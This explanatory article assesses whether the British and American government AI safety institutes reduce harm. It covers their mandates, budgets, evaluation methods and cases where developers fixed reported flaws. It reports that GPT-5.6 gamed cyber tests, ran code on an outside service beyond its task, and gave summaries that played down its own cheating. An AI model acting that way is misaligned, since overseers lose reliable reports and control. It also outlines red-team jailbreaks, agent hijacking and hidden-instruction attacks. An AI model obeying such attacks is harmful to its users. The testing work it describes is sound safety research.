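# Judging the effectiveness of government AI safety institutes

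## What are government AI safety institutes and what are they for?

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches the risks they pose and advises policymakers. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Most of the evidence for judging such institutes comes from these two, UK AISI and CAISI for short.

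The institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. A handful of companies build these models, and in 2023 they also did most of the safety testing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave this as a main reason for setting up the institute, because governments and other outsiders had no way to verify what the companies found. The paper's other reason was that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

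People disagree about whether the institutes have made anyone safer or improved any policy. Judging this requires knowing what the institutes do day to day and what their governments asked them to do.

### How a test works

To test a model, an institute needs access from the developer, which grants it by voluntary agreement and may lawfully refuse. Institute staff often get access before the public does, an arrangement known as pre-deployment testing. UK AISI depends on such agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October 2026 it was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, but Anthropic had not given any organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1. CAISI also works by agreement. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI,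 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The new agreements also cover testing after release and allow for work in classified settings.

Institutes don't need anyone's permission to test open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. For example, the AI Security Institute has published a preliminary assessment, made jointly with CAISI, of how useful the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 would be in a cyberattack.

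Once they have the model, staff measure what it could do if misused. They call this an evaluation, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. In a cyber evaluation, for instance, the model has to break into a simulated company network. One such exercise has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The New York Times reported in 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

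Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, interfere with testing at this stage. They include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its output. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers can't tell how much information about them it could provide. Developers therefore often supply CAISI with versions of their models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed.

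The institutes then test the safeguards by red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The New York Times watched four people at UK AISI try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot declined when they asked for the ingredients, so they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts. The chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

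UK AISI's red team measures how long it takes to find what it calls a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The safeguards improved, at least against this one team, but the team still found a way past those of every system it tested.

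Any judgement of an institute's effectiveness depends most on what happens after testing. The institute shares its results with the developer, and Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problem and report back. The AI minister told Parliament that UK AISI also recommends ways to reduce the risks it has measured (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Government is the other main user of the results. UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, while CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the American government. Officials comment on the evaluations through the taskforce, and some take part in the testing.

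The public sees only part of an institute's work. UK AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of test results. Much of its other research goes only to certain agencies and companies. Developers also publish a system card when they release a model, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card may include the developer's own account of an institute's work.

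The developer alone decides whether to release the model, and an evaluation does not result in a pass or fail. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said from the start that the British institute would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as safe.

Besides testing AI systems, UK AISI researches how to keep people in control of systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. It says it has more than £15 million to award in grants. It also gives away much of its testing software, including Inspect, a tool that outside researchers can use and build on.

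### Names, money and people

The British institute was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023, and for most of its existence it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government broke up that department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that a month later Henry de Zoete, a government AI adviser who had helped set up the institute, became its director.

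The American body was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI here refers to the body under all three names.

The US centre belongs to the Department of Commerce and began within the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for measurement and technical standards. It has become less clear who directs the centre day to day. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information. In November 2026 the Associated Press wrote that officials at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office,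 in a story published as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

Press figures for the institutes' budgets are easy to misread because they cover different periods. UK AISI gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year. Mint's *AI oversight* repeats that figure and adds that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, which must be money for several years. The New York Times compared £360 million in government backing for the institute, evidently also a multi-year total, with the roughly $10 million that CAISI was to receive in 2026 alone. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, so the British institute's annual funding is roughly nine times that of the American one, a much smaller gap than the newspaper's two figures suggest.

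HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI an additional £120 million in October but gave no period for spending it, so nobody can yet work out the institute's new annual budget. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, which it needs for evaluations and research.

Published headcounts for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) may cover different groups of staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees. On its website, the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The newspaper's figure therefore probably covers only the technical staff, or close to it. A count of all staff would be higher, so a published figure well above 100 need not contradict the newspaper's. Pay below the most senior level goes up to £145,000 a year, which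 is high for the British civil service but far below the multimillion-dollar packages that, according to the newspaper, many of the staff gave up at AI companies.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. Several governments' institutes compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026.

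Unlike a safety institute, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and tests models, but it also enforces the AI Act. It can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules. UK AISI has neither power, and its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained.

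### What their governments asked of them

The British institute's founding paper gave it one mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed three functions under that mission: evaluating advanced systems, driving basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

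The evaluations were to cover four areas. The first was how a model might help malicious people, for example with chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. The second was the harm AI might do to society through manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination or damage to democracy. The third was how well safeguards and security measures hold up. The fourth was whether a model could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

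Many of these aims are deliberately modest. The department said the institute would inform regulation but was not itself a regulator. It also conceded that evaluations might never establish the full extent of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work. It expected evaluations to help governments and companies make better decisions and to give early warning of some of the worst risks. It therefore makes little sense to fault UK AISI for failing to block a release, which was never its job. It is fair to ask whether it anticipated important developments, and whether ministers and companies heard about them in time to act.

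The paper set a more demanding expectation for the companies, which were to respond to the institute's findings and act where governments identified potential risks. Under the paper, the government would also maintain the institute's annual funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed that much, so the founders expected someone to check whether it did.

The aims narrowed in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name in February. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that it reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse,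 in partnership with the Home Office, and a new leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they come from.

This changed less than the new name suggests. The institute no longer covers bias and discrimination, which had been a good part of the 2023 list of harms to society. But Kyle kept the concern about systems that act against their operators' wishes, and told the committee chair that governments must not ignore it. The institute also still studies how AI might sway people's views, and how society can cope as critical sectors come to rely on it. The complaint that UK AISI now neglects algorithmic discrimination may be reasonable, but it concerns a minister's decision and is not evidence that the institute does its present job badly.

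The American aims changed more. In its May 2024 strategy, the US AI Safety Institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practice, and support the institutions and coordination that such work needs. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, he presented the change as a break with regulation and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The renamed institute kept the security testing and became industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI.

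When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said they were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear picture of what AI can do and where international competition in AI stands. The British founding paper has no equivalent to the aim of assessing international competition. CAISI could meet that aim by showing the government how far Chinese models trail American ones, without making any model safer.

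## What would count as success, and why is it hard to show?

An institute can do everything its government asked without making anyone safer. It could test every new frontier model and tell ministers exactly what each one can do, and criminals might still use those models just as easily as before. For an institute's work to reduce harm, four things have to happen:

1. The institute turns its money and its access to models into tests.
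2. The tests produce accurate findings about what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold up.
3. A developer or a government learns of the findings and changes something because of them.
4. The change prevents some harm or makes it less severe.

Any of these steps can succeed while the next one fails. A well-funded institute still can't test a model whose developer refuses access. A test can miss a dangerous ability that a determined attacker would bring out. UK AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the limit of what a model can do. A developer can ignore an accurate finding. Even if it fixes the flaw, the fix may prevent no harm, because attackers can move on to another flaw or to an open-weight model.

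Evaluators call what an organisation produces its outputs, and the resulting changes in the world its outcomes. The institutes mostly report their outputs. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports evaluations of 16 models, and Narayan told Parliament that the total was over 30 by October 2025. That is much more testing, but the total would have grown in the same way if no developer had changed anything. Another output, which UK AISI listed among its achievements for 2025, is a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers data sharing and joint publications.

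Some of the first-year claims are closer to outcomes. Other governments and some leading developers had started to use Inspect, the institute's testing software. Sixteen AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. But that promise reduces risk only if it leads the companies to do something they would not otherwise have done.

Counting an institute's outputs can help rule out success but can't establish it. An institute that tested almost nothing could hardly have made models safer, but one that tested 30 models may not have either.

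### Three routes to less harm

The most direct way for an institute to have an effect is to find a flaw in a model and tell the developer, who then fixes it. UK AISI gave the example of a developer that strengthens its safeguards after hearing which attacks got through. Computer Weekly reported similar remarks from the AI minister, who described the institute's job as working with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used". This work succeeds if the model is harder to misuse than it would have been without the institute.

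An institute can also succeed by informing governments. UK AISI wrote that its evaluations give governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". If ministers knew that the next generation of models would be much better at hacking, they could warn hospitals and banks before developers released those models, even if the models themselves didn't change. An institute can succeed even when ministers do nothing, if its tests show that a danger they were about to legislate against isn't there. An institute whose advice every developer ignored could therefore still be worth its budget. In its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the UK government expects the institute's findings both to inform policy decisions and to strengthen safeguards in real systems.

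The slowest route is through rules and standards. An institute's methods or findings may be incorporated into a law, a technical standard or a voluntary code, which then affects companies that never dealt with the institute. This extends the institute's reach, but the rule itself also has to work. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, proposed to check whether AI standards work. The agency would start from a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how an activity should bring about its intended result. AI standards often lack clear measures of success, so an institute could truthfully claim to have shaped a standard when nobody knows whether the standard does any good.

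### Why prevented harm is hard to see

The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluating public programmes, distinguishes between tracking whether a programme's promised benefits have appeared and finding out whether the programme caused them. The second task requires an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. For example, the 40-fold rise in the time UK AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak reflects better safeguards. But developers had their own reasons to improve them, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, so the rise alone doesn't show how much of the improvement the institute caused.

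The counterfactual is hardest to estimate at the last step, where a change in a model or a policy prevents harm, because the harms that most worry the institutes, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help, are rare. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year without an institute and a good institute halves it, the chance of a decade with no disaster is about 90% without the institute and 95% with it. A quiet decade is likely either way, so it is weak evidence that the institute worked. Someone who began the decade thinking the institute was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should end it about 51% confident that it worked. A disaster would lower that confidence to about 34%.

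Prevented harms also leave no record. If a chatbot refuses to help a would-be poisoner who then gives up, nobody files a report. Police and intelligence agencies may hear of some failed attempts, but they can rarely tell which safeguard stopped them, let alone who prompted the developer to build it.

Researchers testing a drug get around such problems by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not, but an institute has no such comparison group. The models that UK AISI does not test differ in other ways from those it does, since their developers may have refused access or the models may be too weak to matter. In principle, an institute could create a comparison group by reporting flaws to a random half of developers and withholding them from the rest. Few people would accept this for a serious flaw, and with so few frontier developers, the result would mean little anyway.

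Finally, an institute's effect is hard to separate from the work of others on the same dangers. Developers have their own red teams, outside researchers publish jailbreaks, and companies compete to sell models that customers trust. Other government bodies are involved too. When asked for a law that would let UK AISI delay or prevent dangerous launches, a minister replied that the institute had tested the Mythos and Fable models before launch and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies and regulators. If British companies then avoided serious attacks, the institute, the cyber centre and the companies' own security staff might each deserve some of the credit.

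Evaluators face these problems outside AI too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) listed small samples, benefits that take years to arrive, and indirect links between spending and results as standing problems for its science and technology programmes in its evaluation strategy. AI may be harder to evaluate than most fields because the models change faster than anyone can complete a long study.

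### How evaluators work without a comparison group

Evaluators have theory-based methods for such cases, in which they write down how a programme should work and then check whether events followed that account. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* recommends these methods to federal evaluators for dealing with complicated programmes and the limits of experiments. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) says that such methods can show that a programme had an effect, but that none of them gives a precise estimate of its size.

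One such method is contribution analysis, for which the annex cites a 2008 guide by the evaluator John Mayne. The evaluator asks whether the programme made a contribution to a result, alongside whatever else was at work. According to the annex, it is reasonable to conclude that it did if four conditions hold:

- The theory of change is plausible, and at least some of the main people involved agree with it.
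- The organisation did what it planned to do.
- The expected chain of results occurred, and the evidence supports the assumptions behind it.
- The evaluator has looked at other influences and either found them insignificant or acknowledged their share.

UK AISI's public record partly meets the first two conditions, since the institute has explained how its tests should lead to safer models and has carried out many tests. The condition about other influences is much harder to meet, because an evaluator has to know what the developers were already doing. An evaluator who skips it has shown only that the institute did its work and that safety then improved.

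The annex also cautions against using contribution analysis where a programme varies widely from place to place, because the method focuses on average effects. The institutes get more access from some developers than from others, so it would probably be safer to analyse each developer separately than to judge an institute as a whole. Calling a study a contribution analysis also doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, which divides the method into six steps, responds to uncertainty among evaluators about what the method involves and what kinds of claims it can support.

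In process tracing, the evaluator takes a single event, lists the possible explanations, and looks for evidence that would exist under one explanation but not the others. The annex's example is a study by Befani and Stedman-Bryce, who tested a claim that a health care campaign in Ghana had influenced government policy. An institute's claim to have changed a policy or a model is the same kind of claim.

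Suppose an institute claims that a developer changed a filter because the institute had reported a jailbreak. The evaluator can look for three kinds of evidence:

- In a hoop test, the claim fails if the evidence is missing but gains little if the evidence is there. The institute's report must have reached the developer before the change.
- In a smoking gun test, the evidence strongly supports the claim if it turns up, but its absence does little damage. An engineer's work order that cites the institute's attack as the reason for the change would be such evidence.
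- In a straw in the wind test, the evidence shifts the balance only slightly either way. A line of thanks to the institute in the system card would be of this sort, because a developer might write it out of politeness.

Evaluators can put numbers on these judgements with Bayesian updating. They need three estimates: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, which is P(C); how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, P(E|C); and how likely it is if the claim is false, P(E|not C). Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the claim once the evidence has turned up:

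P(C|E) = P(E|C) × P(C) / [P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not C) × (1 − P(C))]

The table applies this to the filter, starting from 50% confidence each time. The chances in the second and third columns are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Confidence if it turns up | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report arrived before the change (hoop) | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
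| A work order cites the institute's attack (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| The system card thanks the institute (straw in the wind) | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

According to the annex, the results are only as good as the estimates behind them, and a formula can make guesswork look precise. Still, the exercise shows where the useful evidence is. Outsiders can read a system card, but it barely changes the results. The work order would settle the matter for most people, but it is kept inside the company.

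A related method, contribution tracing, could make the guesswork less one-sided. Before gathering evidence, the evaluator brings interested parties together to agree on what would prove or disprove the claim, and asks some of them to represent rival explanations. An institute's critics could take that role.

### A made-up example with ten flaws

Even a smoking gun doesn't settle everything. It can show that a developer acted on an institute's report, but the developer's own staff might have found the same flaw a week later. The number that matters for the counterfactual is the number of additional fixes, meaning those that would not have happened without the institute:

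Additional fixes = N × f × (1 − a)

Here N is the number of flaws the institute finds, f is the share of them that developers fix, and a is the share of those fixes that developers would have made anyway.

Suppose an institute finds ten flaws (N = 10) and developers fix 70% of them (f = 0.7), for a total of seven fixes. If developers would have made four of those seven fixes anyway (a = 4/7), the number of additional fixes is 10 × 0.7 × 3/7 = 3. The institute could truthfully announce seven fixes, even though only three happened because of its work.

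If developers make seven fixes after an institute's work, the institute's effect depends on how many they would have made on their own. If they would have made none, the institute can be credited with all seven. If they would have made six, it can be credited with one, and if they would have made all seven, it added nothing. The announcement would be the same in every case, so a reader who doesn't know what developers would have done can say only that the true figure lies between zero and seven.

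Comparing institutes by the number of fixes they prompt could be badly misleading. An institute that prompts 30 fixes, 27 of which developers would have made anyway, adds only three, no more than the institute with seven fixes. An institute that wanted impressive totals would look for flaws that are easy to find, which developers are also most likely to find themselves.

Suppose an institute reports ten flaws to a developer. Outsiders can't see how many the developer would have fixed without the report, and even the developer can't fully know. It could check which flaws its staff already knew about when the report arrived, but it would have to guess which of the others they would have found later and whether they would have fixed them. It may also have reasons to overstate the institute's contribution to please a government, or to understate it to make its own security team look good.

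The formula leaves out some things that matter. It gives no credit for a fix that came six months early, although users were safer during those months. It gives a flaw in a filter for rude jokes the same weight as one that lets people get help with nerve agents. It counts only fixes, so someone would still have to show that the three additional ones prevented any harm. It also covers only what the institute achieves through developers, so an institute that scored zero might still have helped ministers.

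### Has anyone formally evaluated an institute?

The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an initial study of UK AISI's processes and impact over its first two years, with findings due by early 2026. The study was to examine how well the organisation had matured and its early effect on AI safety around the world, for instance through its research, its support for a new scientific field and its efforts towards international agreement. These examples did not include fixes to particular models. The first two years ended in November 2025, so the study would also miss the testing of Mythos in 2026.

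A few searches found no published report of the findings, though one may exist. DSIT had promised to publish its evaluations promptly, but the government broke the department up in July 2026, which makes it less clear who would now release this one. Money should not have been the obstacle, since DSIT expected to spend roughly 1% to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluating it, with a smaller share for costly programmes. Even 1% of UK AISI's £66 million a year would be £660,000.

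A contract notice from DSIT (2025) concerns a "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies". Judging by its title, the review examines whether the institute assesses risks soundly. It could therefore help show whether the institute's findings are accurate, but not what anyone did with them.

No national audit office is known to have audited either institute. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits the British government's spending for Parliament, published an overview of DSIT as a whole. Its American counterpart, the GAO, spent most of a year auditing federal AI requirements and the groups that oversee and advise on AI. Neither project evaluated whether an institute had reduced risk.

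## Do developers fix what the institutes find?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described changes they made after the institutes reported flaws to them. It is less clear how well the changes worked, because most of the accounts come from the companies, and the institutes have rarely confirmed in public that a repaired system held up when they tested it again.

### From single tests to repeated ones

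In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the models were released. This showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together, but it is hard to credit the tests with any particular fix. Both companies published accounts of their work with the institutes in September 2025, and neither account mentioned a change resulting from those tests.

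According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's work with the two institutes began with consultations and grew into a partnership in which both had access at various stages of a model's development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) offers a similar lesson, that continuing work can achieve more than one-off tests before a release. After a test reveals a flaw, another test is needed to show whether the fix works.

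### Fixes that the companies described in 2025

The clearest case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to attackers, but then got past those defences by also hijacking the agent, which means tricking it into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

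CAISI probably deserves much of the credit for this fix. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent but red-teamed the released product, so OpenAI's own checks had presumably missed the flaws, and customers were already exposed to them. The attack also required an unusual mix of skills in conventional hacking and in manipulating AI models. Someone else, possibly a criminal, might have found the flaws eventually. OpenAI did not say whether CAISI tested the repaired version.

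UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer, and its results are harder to determine. From May 2025 the institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's systems, including ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their restrictions, and access to the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for dangerous content. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again.

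UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain its classifiers, the models that flag harmful content. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to a change, so outsiders can't work out what share of the flaws it fixed.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Of the public cases, this one has the best evidence that a repair worked, because the institute attacked the improved system and found it harder to break. But the public has only OpenAI's summary of the institute's view, without test results.

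OpenAI had also given the testers advantages that no criminal would have, by switching off account bans for them and showing them how the safeguards worked. It acknowledged that some of the flaws would have been much harder for malicious users to find, so fixing those flaws probably prevented less harm than the number of reports suggests.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested some of these versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Government testers got past the classifiers in several ways, such as planting hidden instructions or disguising harmful requests. Anthropic said that it patched the weakness to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.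 When Anthropic wrote its account, it had not finished dealing with another jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system.

The restructuring could be more useful than a long list of patches, because an attacker can often get round a patch by varying the attack. Anthropic said it kept giving the institutes its latest versions, so they could have tested the new design, but it published no results from such tests. It also did not say which institute found which flaw.

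UK AISI's own account, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, adds little to the two companies' accounts. It names no particular flaw or fix and refers readers to the companies' posts. The institute welcomed those posts, which implied that it accepted them, but this is weak confirmation because a story of successful cooperation makes both the institute and the companies look good.

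Only some of these cases fit the AI minister's description of UK AISI's job as getting flaws fixed before systems are widely used. Anthropic said that government testers found flaws both before and after release, and CAISI found its two flaws in a product that people were already using.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

More recent cases come from system cards. Before the release of GPT-5.5, UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was carrying out a task over several steps. The Decoder reported the same finding, so the jailbreak itself isn't in dispute. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI tried to check the final configuration but couldn't, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

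In the same card, OpenAI said that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external red teaming campaigns, so it could test old attacks against the finished product. OpenAI also responded to the attack that UK AISI found, but the public doesn't know whether that response worked.

The cooperation went further with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often developing them in only hours, and the model seemed to keep its full hacking ability when the testers used them. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them.

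OpenAI said that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. It added that UK AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI had little reason to invent such an unflattering forecast, so it probably reported the institute's view accurately. OpenAI did not report that UK AISI had confirmed the final fixes.

Better evidence would measure an attack's success before and after a fix, as OpenAI did for one of its own attacks. The company used automated tools to search for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, an attacker using the jailbreak could complete 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% that the model completed without it. With the safeguards on, the figure was 10.0% in early tests and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. The protections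 stopped that attack, although another might still get through. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has published such figures for the institute's jailbreaks.

Some of UK AISI's findings about GPT-5.6 had no quick fix. The model tried to cheat in 12% of the samples in the institute's cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. In another test, its summaries for the user often played down behaviour that it had called cheating in its reasoning. Such behaviour comes from a model's training, and a filter may not remove it.

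In its own tests, OpenAI had also seen the model overstep its instructions. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model's greater persistence, called the problem a major focus of research for future models, and advised people to supervise the model when it writes code. UK AISI's findings may help with a later model, but they did not lead to a fix before GPT-5.6 went on sale.

### Who gets credit in the system cards?

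CAISI is largely missing from this more recent record. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Fable 5 is the general-use version of Anthropic's model, and Mythos 5 is a version with fewer safeguards that is for a small number of trusted partners.

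The OpenAI card supports Transformer's account. OpenAI reported several jailbreaks from UK AISI, without giving a number, and said the institute tested cyber abilities, safeguards, alignment and monitorability. Alignment here means whether the model would sabotage safety research, and monitorability means how easily overseers can spot bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions. The card has no section on CAISI.

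Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) follows the same pattern. Its table of contents lists UK AISI's tests of cyber abilities, robustness to attack, alignment and monitorability, but no heading names CAISI. The headings don't show how many flaws the institute found or what Anthropic did about them. Anthropic concluded overall that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

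CAISI may have found more flaws than system cards credit to it, because developers decide what to put in the cards and some of CAISI's work may be too sensitive to publish. The two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent, for example, were disclosed in a company blog post, so a count of credits in two system cards would miss them. An institute also can't find flaws in safeguards that it wasn't asked to test. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described CAISI's tests of the model's biology and cybersecurity capabilities, but the only safeguard tests it described were by UK AISI and other outside testers.

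The cards suggest that UK AISI has done more than CAISI to test the safeguards of the newest models. They are weaker evidence of which institute has prevented more harm, because a single flaw in a widely used product could matter more than several jailbreaks that only an expert could find.

### Would the developers have found the flaws anyway?

How many of these fixes developers would have made without the institutes depends partly on who else was looking for flaws. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI hired four private red teaming organisations, which started in early June 2026 and worked for more than a month. Like UK AISI, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled their attempts. OpenAI said that before launch it had mitigated everything they found. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal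 jailbreaks.

UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round, which suggests that the other testers had missed some of the weaknesses or that OpenAI had not yet fixed them. This is some evidence, but not proof, that the institute contributed something beyond the other testers' work, because OpenAI did not say how much the teams' findings overlapped or which team reported each weakness first.

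If new jailbreaks are easy to find, fixing a few of them may not help much. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and developers fix ten that an institute reported. An attacker would need only about 11% more time, on average, to find one of the remaining 90. The institute might deserve credit for all ten fixes, even though they would barely slow an attacker down.

This calculation is too pessimistic if the institute finds the weaknesses attackers would be most likely to find, or if one report leads to a broader repair. Anthropic's restructuring was such a repair, and in 2025 OpenAI used UK AISI's jailbreaks to measure and improve its whole monitoring system. An institute probably reduces risk more by prompting changes like these than by getting developers to block individual jailbreaks.

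UK AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, so the model may eventually provide a rough comparison with those the institute did test. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, a later review could still uncover problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. If UK AISI later found serious flaws that Anthropic and its American testers had missed, that would be evidence that its pre-release access to earlier models had mattered.

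### Did safeguards become 40 times stronger?

UK AISI's best-known evidence that safeguards are improving is the roughly 40-fold rise in the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes the rise as happening across multiple model generations, which makes it sound like a steady trend. But the comparison in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers only two models, released six months apart, and only certain kinds of malicious request.

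The report's summary does not name the two models, which may have come from different developers. If one company had invested heavily in safeguards and the other hadn't, testing the models in the opposite order would have produced a 40-fold fall. The institute noted that safeguards work much better on some models than on others. Its figure describes the best-protected systems, not the industry as a whole.

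Chance could also account for some of the difference, since a red team may get lucky with one model and unlucky with another. Suppose the testers searched each model once, with a constant chance of success per hour. If the two models were equally well protected, the second search would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in about 1 case in 41. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but under these assumptions the true improvement could plausibly be between about twofold and several hundredfold. Repeated searches by different teams would narrow that range.

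The time also depends on the testers' access, tools and skill. A team that can see a classifier's labels will probably find a way past it sooner than one that has to guess them, so the comparison is fair only if the testers had similar access to both models. The AI Security Institute has developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a count of experts' hours may leave out much of the work that computers do. If the testers had become more skilled between the two tests, the 40-fold figure would understate how much the safeguards had improved.

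The institutes may have caused some of the improvement. In 2025 they sent OpenAI and Anthropic detailed reports, and both companies changed their safeguards in response. But individual fixes would hardly be enough to explain such a large rise. In the example with 100 equally easy weaknesses, developers would have to remove about 97 or 98 of them to make an attacker's search take 40 times as long. A new layer of protection or a redesign is a likelier explanation, and the institutes deserve some credit for that only if their findings prompted it.

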